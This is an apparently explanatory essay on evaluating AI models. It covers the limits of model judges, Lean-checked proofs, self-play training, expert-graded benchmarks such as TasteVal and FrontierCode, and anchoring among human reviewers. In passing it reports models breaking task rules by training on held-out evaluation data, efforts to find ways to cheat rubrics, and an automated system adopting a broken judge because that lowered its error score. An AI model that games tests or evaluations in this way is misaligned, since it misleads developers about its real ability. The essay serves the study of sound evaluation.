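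Splitting the test by subject didn't change much either, although a judge that is weaker overall might still be stronger in a subject like chemistry and save more expert grades there. When GPT-4 graded two stronger models, the benefit was below two in all 57 subjects. When Claude, one of those stronger models, graded GPT-4, the benefit exceeded two in only six.

Newer models would give different numbers, but the theorem depends on how good the judge is relative to the model it grades, not on how good either is on its own.

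### What the limit does not cover

The theorem is about estimating an average score, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and the correction doesn't help with that. Adding 0.066 to every score in a group also adds 0.066 to the group's mean, which leaves each attempt's advantage unchanged in group relative policy optimization. The theorem also doesn't show that training with a weak judge must fail, since random mistakes may only slow training down.

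The theorem is also much less relevant when judging is easier than doing the task, as it often is with a sound reference answer, because the judge's agreement rate can then be far above b. This is a reason for experts to spend some of their time writing reference answers and rubrics instead of grading. A thousand expert grades combined with a weak judge are worth at most two thousand expert grades alone, but an expert's rubric can improve the judge, and developers can reuse the rubric for every new model.

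Cheap human graders face the same limit as models, because the mathematics doesn't depend on who or what produces the cheap grades. If non-experts agree with experts no more often than the model being graded is right, hiring more of them can at most double the value of the experts' grades. RAND's finding that GPT-4.1 can match non-experts is a good reason to stop paying non-experts to grade difficult work, but it doesn't justify dropping the experts.

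### Judges with roughly known error rates

The correction saves so little because the developer has to learn the judge's error rates from the same few expert grades. If someone already knew p and q, the judge's average score would be enough to work out the model's true score:

b = (s − (1 − q)) / (p + q − 1)

In the example, this is (0.834 − 0.42) / 0.46 = 0.90, with no expert grades. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives how much known error rates would add to expert grades. With n expert grades and N further judge grades, each expert grade would be worth 1 + (N/n)ρ² times as much. For 1,000 expert grades and 100,000 judge grades, that factor is about 14.8, compared with 1.16 when the error rates are unknown. It would keep growing as the judge graded more answers.

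In practice, nobody knows the judge's error rates exactly, and rates measured on an old model may be wrong for a new one. Suppose a developer assumes that the judge accepts 88% of good answers, but it accepts 84% of the new model's good answers because they are more unusual. The judge's average score would fall to 79.8%, and the formula would estimate the model's true score as 82% when it is 90%. Collecting more judge grades would make the developer more confident in the 82% figure without correcting it.

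Shen and colleagues use the expert-graded sample to calculate a plausible range for each error rate. They then estimate the true score by finding the value that, together with error rates within those ranges, best fits all the grades. This makes the estimate slightly biased but steadier. The theorem of Dorner and colleagues covers only methods that are right on average, so it doesn't rule out a gain from accepting some bias.

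So far, the gains are modest. The researchers measured mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. On tests involving toxic comments and unsafe replies, the basic method reduced this error by up to about 9% compared with existing corrections. A version that estimates separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative they tried. These reductions are roughly what 10% and 43% more expert grades would achieve, and they were largest when expert grades were scarce.

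The judges in these tests were also much larger than the models they graded. For example, Llama 3.3 70B graded Alpaca-7B for safety. Both problems are worse when a developer grades its strongest model on work that few people can do, because the judge is no stronger than the model and each new model may make kinds of mistakes that the judge has not been tested on. Experts would then have to measure the judge's error rates again.

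## When a machine check can take the expert's place

The limit on how many expert grades a model judge can save doesn't apply to a grader that is almost never wrong. Some tasks have such a grader. A program can check a formal proof. Some answers, like a completed Sudoku, are hard to find but easy to test. A computer can also judge some decisions by measuring their results. In each case, someone still has to decide what to check.

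### Proofs that a computer can check

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver must assign true or false to n variables so that every condition on a list is met. Each condition gives required values for three variables and is met if at least one of them has its required value. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n attempts. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(δn) steps on the hardest puzzles, for some fixed δ greater than zero. OpenAI's model found a method whose number of steps has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, so on large enough puzzles it takes fewer than 2^(δn) steps, however small δ is.

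Because the claim covers puzzles of every size, settling it required a proof, not just running the method on examples. OpenAI's proof came with a version checked in Lean, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). To use Lean, an author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms (statements accepted without proof) and earlier steps. The kernel doesn't have to find the proof or understand why it works, and it rejects the proof if any step fails.

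This is a clear counterexample to a general need for experts. The model did something that no expert had done, and nobody had to know more than the model to confirm it. Unlike a model judge, Lean's kernel doesn't get worse as problems get harder. There are other cases too. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists ten results from 2026, including a proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture in every dimension.

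Lean guarantees that the theorem, exactly as written, follows from the axioms. As with the Erdős problems, someone still has to confirm that this is the theorem people care about, and familiar symbols can be misleading. In Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), 3 − 5 equals 0, because natural numbers can't be negative. A formal statement can therefore look like a famous conjecture but be false, or trivially true, because of an overlooked case. A formal statement of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has to define a step of computation. If one step could do unlimited work, a fast method for 3-SAT would be easy to write but would have no bearing on the hypothesis.

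The assumptions behind a machine-checked proof need reading too. Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean* is a software package, and its description presents it as a machine-verified proof that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems whose solutions are easy to check can't be solved quickly. P versus NP is still open. The description also mentions two added axioms, which it calls classical results with published proofs. Lean doesn't check whether an added axiom is true, so if either one is false or slightly misstated, the conclusion may be worthless. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, but a complexity theorist has to judge whether these two match the published results.

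An OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. It showed that a smooth fluid that starts at rest can develop a singularity in finite time. At a singularity, Scientific American explains, the equations make the fluid's speed infinite. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that formalising and verifying the argument took another 17 hours with GPT-6 Astra, and that the published result was narrower than the announcement had suggested. Because Lean checked the proof, nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics, but someone who knows the original open problem well must still work out how the theorem relates to it.

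Checking that the formal statement is right takes an expert, but it is much less work than refereeing the proof. The expert has to understand the question but doesn't need to be able to answer it. Once the statement is right, Lean can grade any number of attempts.

### Answers that are easy to test

Some answers don't even need a proof checker. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant is calculated from the map's derivatives, and if it isn't zero at a point, the map is reversible near that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero constant everywhere, the whole map is reversible.

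In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with Fable 5. It was short enough for a social media post, as Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* recounts. The map takes x, y and z to these three numbers:

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A routine calculation shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere. But the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map can't be reversed. At the second point, for instance, F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and anyone who can do fractions can check the rest.

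Finding the map was harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao points out that around 1,300 coefficients in the determinant have to cancel, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. The conjecture is now known to be false in three or more dimensions and remains open in two.

Even here, people did some of the specifying. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. They checked the map again in Isabelle, another proof checker, and proved that the entries of their formal Jacobian are correct. That second proof rules out one way a formal statement can fail to mean what its author intended.

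Tao set out to explain why such a map exists, which neither calculation does. Experts did similar work in May 2026, after an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Thomas Bloom says people still play a vital role in discussing, digesting and improving the proof. That work matters a great deal to mathematics, but a developer who only needs to know whether an attempt succeeded can do without it. In *Erdos90*, plby has since provided a formal Lean proof of the OpenAI model's result too.

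### Models that set their own problems

RLVE's puzzles are also hard to solve and easy to check, but people had to invent each type. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had one model both write the problems and solve them, and ran code to check the answers.

The model writes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. Suppose the program sorts a list and removes repeats, so that [3, 1, 3] becomes [1, 3]. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that gives [1, 3], or write the program from examples of what it does. If the task is to find an input, the computer runs the program on the solver's answer and accepts any input that gives [1, 3], so [1, 3, 3] is as correct as the original.

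The model is rewarded for correct answers when it solves problems, and for difficulty when it sets them. The setter's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always or never succeeds. A problem solved in a quarter of attempts therefore gives the setter a reward of 0.75. This encourages the model to set problems near the limit of what it can solve and to avoid those it would learn nothing from.

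Trained without outside problems, the small coding model Qwen2.5-7B-Coder gained about 10 points on average across coding and math tests. A 3-billion-parameter version gained about 6 points and a 14-billion-parameter version about 13. Unlike the models that Shafayat and colleagues trained on majority votes, the solver can't raise its reward by agreeing with itself, because the computer's output doesn't depend on the model's confidence in its answers.

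*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) applies the idea to real software projects. One model plants bugs and learns to repair them, and tests determine whether each repair works. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose by about 10 points. *R-Zero* (2025) applies self-play to mathematics problems that no program could check, and uses a majority vote to choose the reference answers instead. Those answers became less accurate as the problems got harder, as expected from the argument about grading at the frontier.

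Encouragingly, some of the skill carried over to mathematics even though Absolute Zero's problems were all about code. But code and mathematics both have definite answers, and no interpreter can check a legal argument. The setter's reward also depends only on difficulty, so a tedious program can receive the same reward as an instructive one. People chose the kinds of problem and used outside tests to find out whether the practice had been worthwhile.

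### Measuring what an experiment achieves

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) let models and experts choose which experiment to run next. They then had the experiments run and measured the results, so they didn't need experienced researchers to grade the choices.

TasteVal has eight AI research tasks in areas such as choosing training data and fine-tuning a model. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Opus 4.8, runs it on an H100 (a chip for training models) and reports back, and the model under test decides what to try next. Each run can use the chip for up to 40 hours. A program then scores the chosen submission on data hidden from the model. Twenty-four experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and the University of Oxford, attempted the tasks with the same coding agent and budgets. They couldn't use AI to design experiments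 or interpret the results.

The main measure is how much computing time each needs to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's hours / model's hours

If an expert finishes 40 hours with a score that the model had reached after 20, the multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 against the best expert attempt on each task. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably ahead, but the size of its lead is very uncertain. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only about every 14.6 months, and there is no sign that this rate is increasing.

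The models could outperform the experts without anyone having to judge whether a proposed experiment was wise. If the comparison had relied on expert approval, reviewers could easily have marked down an unusual choice that worked.

The score measures only how well a submission does on the hidden data. People had to choose a score worth improving and make it hard to cheat, and each task took an average of 30 hours to design and build. A model looked for rule-breaking after every run, and people confirmed whatever it flagged. The most common violation was training on the data meant for checking progress.

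The transcripts contain information that the score leaves out. The strongest experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 submissions by originality, and it found none with a component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions had one either, so this isn't evidence that experts are more inventive.

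A badly specified measurement can give a broken judge a better score than a working one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that rewrote a model judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings on a five-point scale. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced prose that the software couldn't parse, so the software filled in a 3 for everything. Since 3 was closer to the average rating than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, the error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken version.

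Wahi's remedy is to let mechanical checks overrule a model judge but never the reverse. He keeps the judge for questions that no rule can settle, such as whether a new instruction will work on other cases. This seems right as long as people test the checks as skeptically as they test the judge.

### Code that passes its tests

Tests are the usual machine check for code, but code can pass them without being good enough to use. In a study by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, software maintainers reviewed code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers decide which changes to *merge*, or accept into a project. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes they reviewed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

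The Decoder reports that four developers reviewed 296 contributions, and that many rejections were for failing to fix the underlying problem, not for style. Better tests could catch many of those failures. Models from mid-2024 to late 2025 wrote the code, and they couldn't revise it after feedback as a human programmer would. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on what models can do.

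OpenAI's audit of the same test set had found tests that were too strict, so the set's tests rejected some correct solutions and accepted some wrong ones. OpenAI attributes this partly to programmers writing tests to check a specific change rather than to define what every correct solution must do.

With FrontierCode, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tries to grade whether a maintainer would merge a change. For the first version, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). The grading combines tests, rubrics and other automatic checks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) keeps most of this method but has larger tasks and 43% more *blocking* criteria, which a solution must meet to score anything.

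Suppose a user reports a bug in one function, and a similar function nearby has the same bug. A model fixes only the first and does everything else well. It might get 8 out of 10 if the points were added up, as they are in HealthBench, but it gets zero if fixing both is a blocking criterion. Cognition calls criteria like this "thoroughness", because a good programmer would infer the requirement without being told. Other criteria cover preferences that users rarely state, such as reusing existing code and writing tests that would catch real bugs.

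Eight models scored within 11 points of one another on version 1.1, but their scores spanned 28 points on version 2.0. Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2. The tasks changed along with the criteria, so the wider spread doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from unstated requirements.

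A finished task can be graded without a maintainer, but the grading relies on judgements maintainers have already made. According to The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), they decide what each rubric covers, how much each criterion weighs and which criteria block a solution that fails them. To test these choices, the task's author tries to pass with a deliberately wrong solution, then writes a different valid one to see whether the rubric is too rigid. Devin, Cognition's coding agent, looks for further ways to cheat, and the company's researchers solve a random selection of tasks themselves.

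The Context objects that all this only moves the definition of good code from one person to a group. This objection has some merit. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the code that the project had accepted, partly because reviewers found faults in the original. The standard is therefore not simply what maintainers normally merge. This is probably an improvement for a test of code quality, since one of those faults was a security vulnerability that an AI agent found. But it makes a score of 45% a poor estimate of how often a busy maintainer would accept the model's work.

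### The divide between verifiable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect AI to keep improving quickly. A plausible cause of the gap is that developers can get as much training feedback from a reliable automated check as their computing power allows, while feedback on open-ended work takes experts' time.

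Research is a useful example because some parts of it are much easier to measure than others. TasteVal gives models a problem and a score to improve. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals, and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

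When a model and an expert disagree about a proposal, a test like TASTE cannot show which was right. *IdeaTaste* (2026) offers some evidence. Its more than 90,000 AI-written proposals reached only 18% of the human level at matching the ideas researchers went on to pursue. When experts reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them, the AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which suggests that the low match was not due to models spotting good ideas that people had missed.

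A task that needs an expert's judgment can also become a little more checkable each time someone writes down one of the expert's preferences as a criterion. A maintainer's preference for reusing existing code, for example, was a matter of taste until someone wrote it down.

It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing. Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions of four TasteVal tasks, in which the models knew that a hidden score existed but not how to calculate it. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. The newer model was therefore about eight times as efficient as the older one on the normal tasks and more than nine times on the messy ones. If progress depended on having a clear score to aim at, the newer model's advantage should have shrunk. This is weak evidence because it comes from only two models and four tasks. The experts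 also never tried the messy versions.

The researchers could measure the final results, even though the models couldn't. The same experiment would need experts to grade the work if nobody could measure its quality afterwards.

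## How experts review models' drafts, what it costs and where they err

Programs can't score most professional work, so developers pay people to judge it. Mercor, one large supplier, recruits professionals and sells their work to AI developers. Katherine Bindley of The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026, in an article carried by Mint, that Mercor had hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025 and that its clients had included OpenAI and Anthropic. It offered up to $45 an hour for video editing, $150 for poetry and $250 for dermatology.

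Some contractors write instructions and rubrics, some write reference answers, and others grade models' answers or check earlier contractors' work. One contractor Bindley interviewed, a car journalist who had lost his job after more than 20 years, spends 20 to 30 hours a week critiquing news articles that models wrote. On a careful project, someone who didn't write the draft approves it. The reviewer looks for missing information, wrong answers and criteria that a good answer could fail. For the hardest tasks, a second expert may also solve the task blind, and a third person settles any disagreement.

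The startup founders and researchers who spoke to Barber and Denain thought the main bottleneck was maintaining quality as the number of tasks grows. One founder said that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and controlling quality is. A researcher at a newer lab wondered how anyone can be sure that contractors aren't "just using LLMs".

A Mercor spokeswoman told Bindley that the company had caught contractors using AI to critique AI, though she gave no numbers. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to prevent this. A developer who pays for an expert's verdict but gets a chatbot's is worse off than if they had asked the chatbot themselves, because they will trust the verdict more. If the contractor uses the same model that wrote the draft, the review will also miss the errors that model tends to miss.

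Tracking software can record that a reviewer spent an hour on a task, but not whether the reviewer thought about it. A more direct check would be to slip in some drafts with known faults and count how many each reviewer catches.

Working conditions probably make the problem worse. If a contractor has one hour to check a task that takes five hours to do properly, the easiest way to get paid is to approve it. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, one contractor says that a client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over, while the project's workforce tripled. That is one person's account, but Josh Dzieza spoke with dozens of workers for The Verge, and Longreads describes the work he documented as low-paying and precarious.

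### What a task costs

Barber and Denain's interviewees said most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, and a few especially complex software tasks cost $20,000. At $150 an hour, $200 to $2,000 would pay for about 1.3 to 13 hours of an expert's time, before the supplier's cut. A blind solve of a seven-hour task would cost $1,050, so a task priced near $200 can't have included one unless it was very short.

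Environments cost extra. A copy of a website typically costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality imitation of a complex product like Slack. Exclusive use of a task or environment costs roughly four to five times as much. Chae and colleagues' system copied websites for $3.60 each, but about a quarter of its graders were faulty.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that labs should pay more for tasks because training on them is so expensive. They wrote it for Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks, and the article ends by advertising jobs there. Their calculation uses *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a model writes:

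cost of one use = tokens per attempt × price per token × number of attempts

Using a task once in training costs $480 in computing if the model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens. Labs reuse tasks in several training runs, and five uses would cost $2,400. Erdil and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to spend that much on computing for a task that cost $100. In August 2025, they predicted that within about a year labs would be paying a few thousand dollars per task to train their flagship models.

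Several of these inputs are uncertain. Attempts at the time averaged about 100,000 tokens, and the figure of 500,000 assumes another year of fivefold growth. At 100,000 tokens, five uses would cost $480, roughly the authors' minimum sensible price in 2025. The $15 is what customers paid for the output of Grok 4, a model from xAI. That is the right cost for a lab that could otherwise sell the computing time, but too high for one with idle chips. The number of attempts comes from one earlier model, DeepSeek-R1. With eight attempts per use, each use would cost only $60.

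It also doesn't follow that labs should spend about as much on a task as on the computing. How much more a lab should pay depends on how many more sound tasks it would get for the money. Suppose that 70% of tasks costing $100 are sound, and that better checking would raise this to 90%. Each task uses $2,400 of computing whether it is sound or not, so the cost per sound task is:

cheap tasks: ($100 + $2,400) / 0.7 ≈ $3,570

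better tasks: (price + $2,400) / 0.9

The better tasks are worth buying at up to about $810, eight times the price of the cheap ones. If only 30% of the cheap tasks were sound, that limit would rise to $5,100. If computing cost $480 per task, as it might have in 2025, the $810 limit would fall to about $270.

This calculation may overstate the loss from a broken task, because a lab can drop the task after its first use if it turns out to be useless, which might waste $480 instead of $2,400. It may also understate the loss, because a task with a wrong answer key may train the model to make a mistake. The argument for expensive tasks is therefore strongest near the frontier of what models can do, where selecting for tasks that models fail also selects for broken ones.

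The forecast had not come true by January 2026, when the top of the usual price range was still $2,000. It had about seven months left, so the interviews don't show whether it was right. Some tasks do cost that much to make. The developers who wrote the first version of FrontierCode spent over 40 hours on each task, which would come to more than $4,000 at $100 an hour. But FrontierCode is a test, and its makers can reuse it for every new model.

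Reported totals don't suggest that labs spend as much on data as on computing either. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. The comparison is rough because these are different companies and much of that computing is unrelated to purchased tasks. At $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, which helps explain why managing reviewers is harder than finding them.

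### Brendan Foody's case for experts

In an October 2025 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen (*Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Conversations with Tyler), Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, argued that the most useful thing experts can do is define the tests, because researchers improve models very quickly once they can measure a skill. In fields such as law, the right approach often isn't written down, so a model can't learn it until an expert turns it into data. Foody expects models to automate perhaps 50% or 75% of what experts do and to struggle with the last 25% for a very long time.

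He also argues that a poet can be worth $150 an hour because the poet teaches the model once, and the model can then use the lesson with billions of users. He thinks contributors don't need to know how AI works, as long as they can find where a model goes wrong in their own field.

Cowen objected that, according to Immanuel Kant, a rubric can't capture taste. Foody replied that people with taste can repeatedly choose between two answers until the model learns their preferences. This method doesn't require anyone to state a rule, but the results depend heavily on who is choosing. Cowen cited studies in which people often preferred AI-written poems to human poems that readers with more developed taste considered better. Foody said it was up to the labs to decide whose preferences to follow.

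His point about unwritten knowledge is convincing. It fits the mathematics exams in which model judges had the full marking scheme and still misjudged how many marks to take off. The "last 25%" is much weaker, since it is a guess from someone whose company sells experts' time. It is also hard to reconcile with his first point, because if models quickly learn whatever experts write down, experts will stay necessary only if some knowledge always remains unwritten. Foody seems to expect this, because he thinks people will keep giving models longer and more complicated work, eventually including 100-day jobs.

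### Correcting a draft instead of writing afresh

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, a habit psychologists call *anchoring*. An expert who reviews a model's draft to save time may therefore stay too close to the draft.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured the effect of a model's suggestions on 410 online workers. Most of them labelled excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, choosing from a list of themes such as "vaccine hesitancy". Some workers saw labels that a model had proposed, while others saw no suggestions. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

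The workers who saw suggestions adopted them so often that the overall mix of labels changed significantly. They also felt more confident and believed they understood the task better. But they weren't any faster, averaging 66 to 91 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 for those who saw no suggestions, though their time included an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI didn't noticeably change how helpful they found them.

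A model's suggestions influence experts too. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' labels matched a model's 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. If a developer used the second set of labels as an answer key, the same model would score about 28 points higher than with the first. Schroeder and colleagues also found that models scored significantly better against labels that people had made with a model's help.

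Higher agreement isn't bad in itself, because some of the suggestions may have been better than what people would have written. Testing whether reviewers catch mistakes requires giving them suggestions that are known to be wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists. The radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. With each mammogram, they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct rating.

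| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The exact figures won't carry over to other settings, because the suggestions didn't come from a real AI product and the experimenters had deliberately made them look reliable.

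The accuracy of the final answers depends heavily on the quality of the drafts. Suppose an expert approved or corrected drafts at the rates in the last row. If 90% of the drafts were right, about 79% of the final answers would be right, but if only 30% were right, the figure would fall to about 57%. The same expert, reviewing just as carefully, would therefore produce a much worse answer key for tasks near the limit of the model's ability, where fewer drafts are right.

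Hard tasks also seem to make people more trusting, which makes the problem worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to check. Explanations don't reliably help, and sometimes they increase trust in wrong advice. The review also describes a simulated diagnosis study in which 223 health professionals were far more likely to decide correctly with correct AI advice, but were less accurate with wrong advice than with none.

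Polished writing may have a smaller effect of the same kind. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors who edited abstracts changed about 63 fewer characters (only about ten words) when AI had written the text than when a person had. The AI abstracts may have needed less editing, but when authors didn't know the source, they were also more confident in their edits to the AI text.

### Writing the criteria first

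In *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, the computer scientist Laura Dietz criticises the two usual ways of involving people in grading. In the first, a person checks and corrects a model judge's scores. Reviewers tend to approve whatever the judge decided, especially when short of time, and developers who use those corrections to improve the judge are partly training it on its own opinions. In the second, people grade everything themselves before seeing any machine score. This avoids anchoring, but it is slow and tedious, and two people giving a long answer a single score often interpret the rubric differently.

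Dietz proposes that experts decide what a good answer must contain and a model then do the repetitive work of searching many answers for those points. In the knee example, a physician who began by listing the essentials would probably have included the warning about warfarin that the model's draft left out. RubricBench's annotators worked this way.

Dietz raises a difficulty with her own approach. Shankar and colleagues found in 2024 that people refine their criteria as they grade, and that some criteria depend on the particular answers they see. An expert who writes the list first will therefore leave things out, such as a mistake that nobody would expect until a model made it. It would be sensible for the expert to write a first list alone, then add to it after reading a varied sample of answers, and look at a model's suggestions only at the end. Dietz and her colleagues are working on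 tools that show experts which of their points an answer already covers, so they can concentrate on what is new. She offers the approach as a better division of labour but doesn't report a trial comparing it with the alternatives.

Indirect support comes from model judges, which also benefit from fixing their criteria in advance. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a judge wrote one rubric per question and applied it to every pair of answers. It contradicted itself 16.1% less often than when it compared the answers without a rubric.

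### Whether human labels can be the standard

In the same work, Feng and colleagues go further and propose testing model judges without human labels, by measuring whether a judge is consistent. Developers usually test a judge by comparing it with people, but people disagree with one another, miss subtle errors in long answers and favour answers that match their own false beliefs.

The main test shows a judge two answers, then the same two in the opposite order. If the preference changes, the judgement is inconsistent. A second test checks for preferences that can't fit into any ranking, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The easy set has answers from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, one model wrote all six answers to each question, so the differences are subtle.

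The researchers also tested 20 graduate students on 50 of the questions. The students' judgements were inconsistent for 14.5% of pairs in the easy set and 33.2% in the hard set, compared with 7.2% and 25.0% for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The students spent an average of 10.4 minutes on each hard comparison, so they weren't just rushing.

The comparison is unfair to the students, because different people judged the two orders. It sets how often two people disagree against how often the model disagrees with itself. A person who judged both orders would probably have been more consistent, if only because they remembered their first verdict. Some of the hard pairs may also have been so close in quality that neither choice was wrong.

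A judge can be consistent without being accurate. One that always picked the longer answer would never contradict itself or form a circle of preferences. Feng and colleagues reply that, among 13 models, the less consistent ones also made more errors on LLMBar, an existing test of judges, with a correlation of about 0.8. This is good evidence that inconsistency is a useful warning sign for models. But people wrote LLMBar's labels, so the evidence that developers can do without human labels still depends on them.

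Reviewers still disagree often enough to make a single expert's verdict an unreliable basis for an answer key. Two students chose differently on a third of the hard pairs, and even GDPval's experienced professionals agreed with each other only 71% of the time. If each expert is right 82% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three will be right about 91% of the time, at three times the cost. The gain is smaller if the experts share a misconception, as with panels of models.

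Some disagreement among experts is worth keeping. Foody wants his poets to disagree to some extent, because they are likely to differ on unusual answers. On a question of taste, the share of experts who preferred an answer may be a better label than a single verdict they were forced to agree on. Experts who disagree about a question with a right answer still need to find out which of them made a mistake.

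### Giving reviewers a model's help

A model can also help the reviewer, and the best evidence for this comes from medicine. In the randomised trial *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists who worked with a model called AMIE made fewer errors overall, and evaluators preferred their assessments more often. However, the cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. In one case, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that the scan report didn't mention. The cardiologists usually noticed such errors, and AMIE corrected itself when they asked about them.

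Giving experts a good model doesn't reliably improve their work. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through diagnostic cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Unlike the radiologists who trusted bad advice, these physicians apparently made too little use of the model's good advice.

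A model that writes critiques might be easier to use well, because it points to a specific fault that the reviewer can check. Its usefulness depends heavily on how often it raises false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts have a serious fault, and the model flags 40 of them along with 95 (10%) of the 950 sound drafts. Only 40 of the 135 flags are correct, but checking 135 drafts is much less work than checking 1,000.

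The ten faulty drafts that the model didn't flag are the greater danger, because a reviewer may take the lack of a flag as approval. It would be safer for reviewers to form their own opinion before they see the model's critique, and to check some unflagged drafts.

Models that review in bulk can become anchored too, because their earlier verdicts can influence later ones. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model and 45 scientists assessed reviewers' comments on papers from the Nature group of journals. When several comments on one paper raised similar concerns about replication, the model called them all significant, with nearly the same reasoning each time, while the experts rated them only marginally significant. The model judged all of a paper's comments in a single conversation, so an early verdict affected the later ones. Starting a new conversation for each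 comment should reduce this, though the model would have to read the paper again every time.

### When the work exceeds the experts too

Expert review improves a set of drafts only if the experts are right more often than the drafts where the two differ. Suppose an expert changes 100 yes-or-no answers and is right about 40 of them. The changes fix 40 answers and spoil 60, which leaves the set worse than before. The same might have happened in the 2024 trial if the physicians had been asked to correct the model's diagnoses. A developer can check for this problem by taking a sample of the changes and having other experts choose between the two answers without knowing which came from the model.

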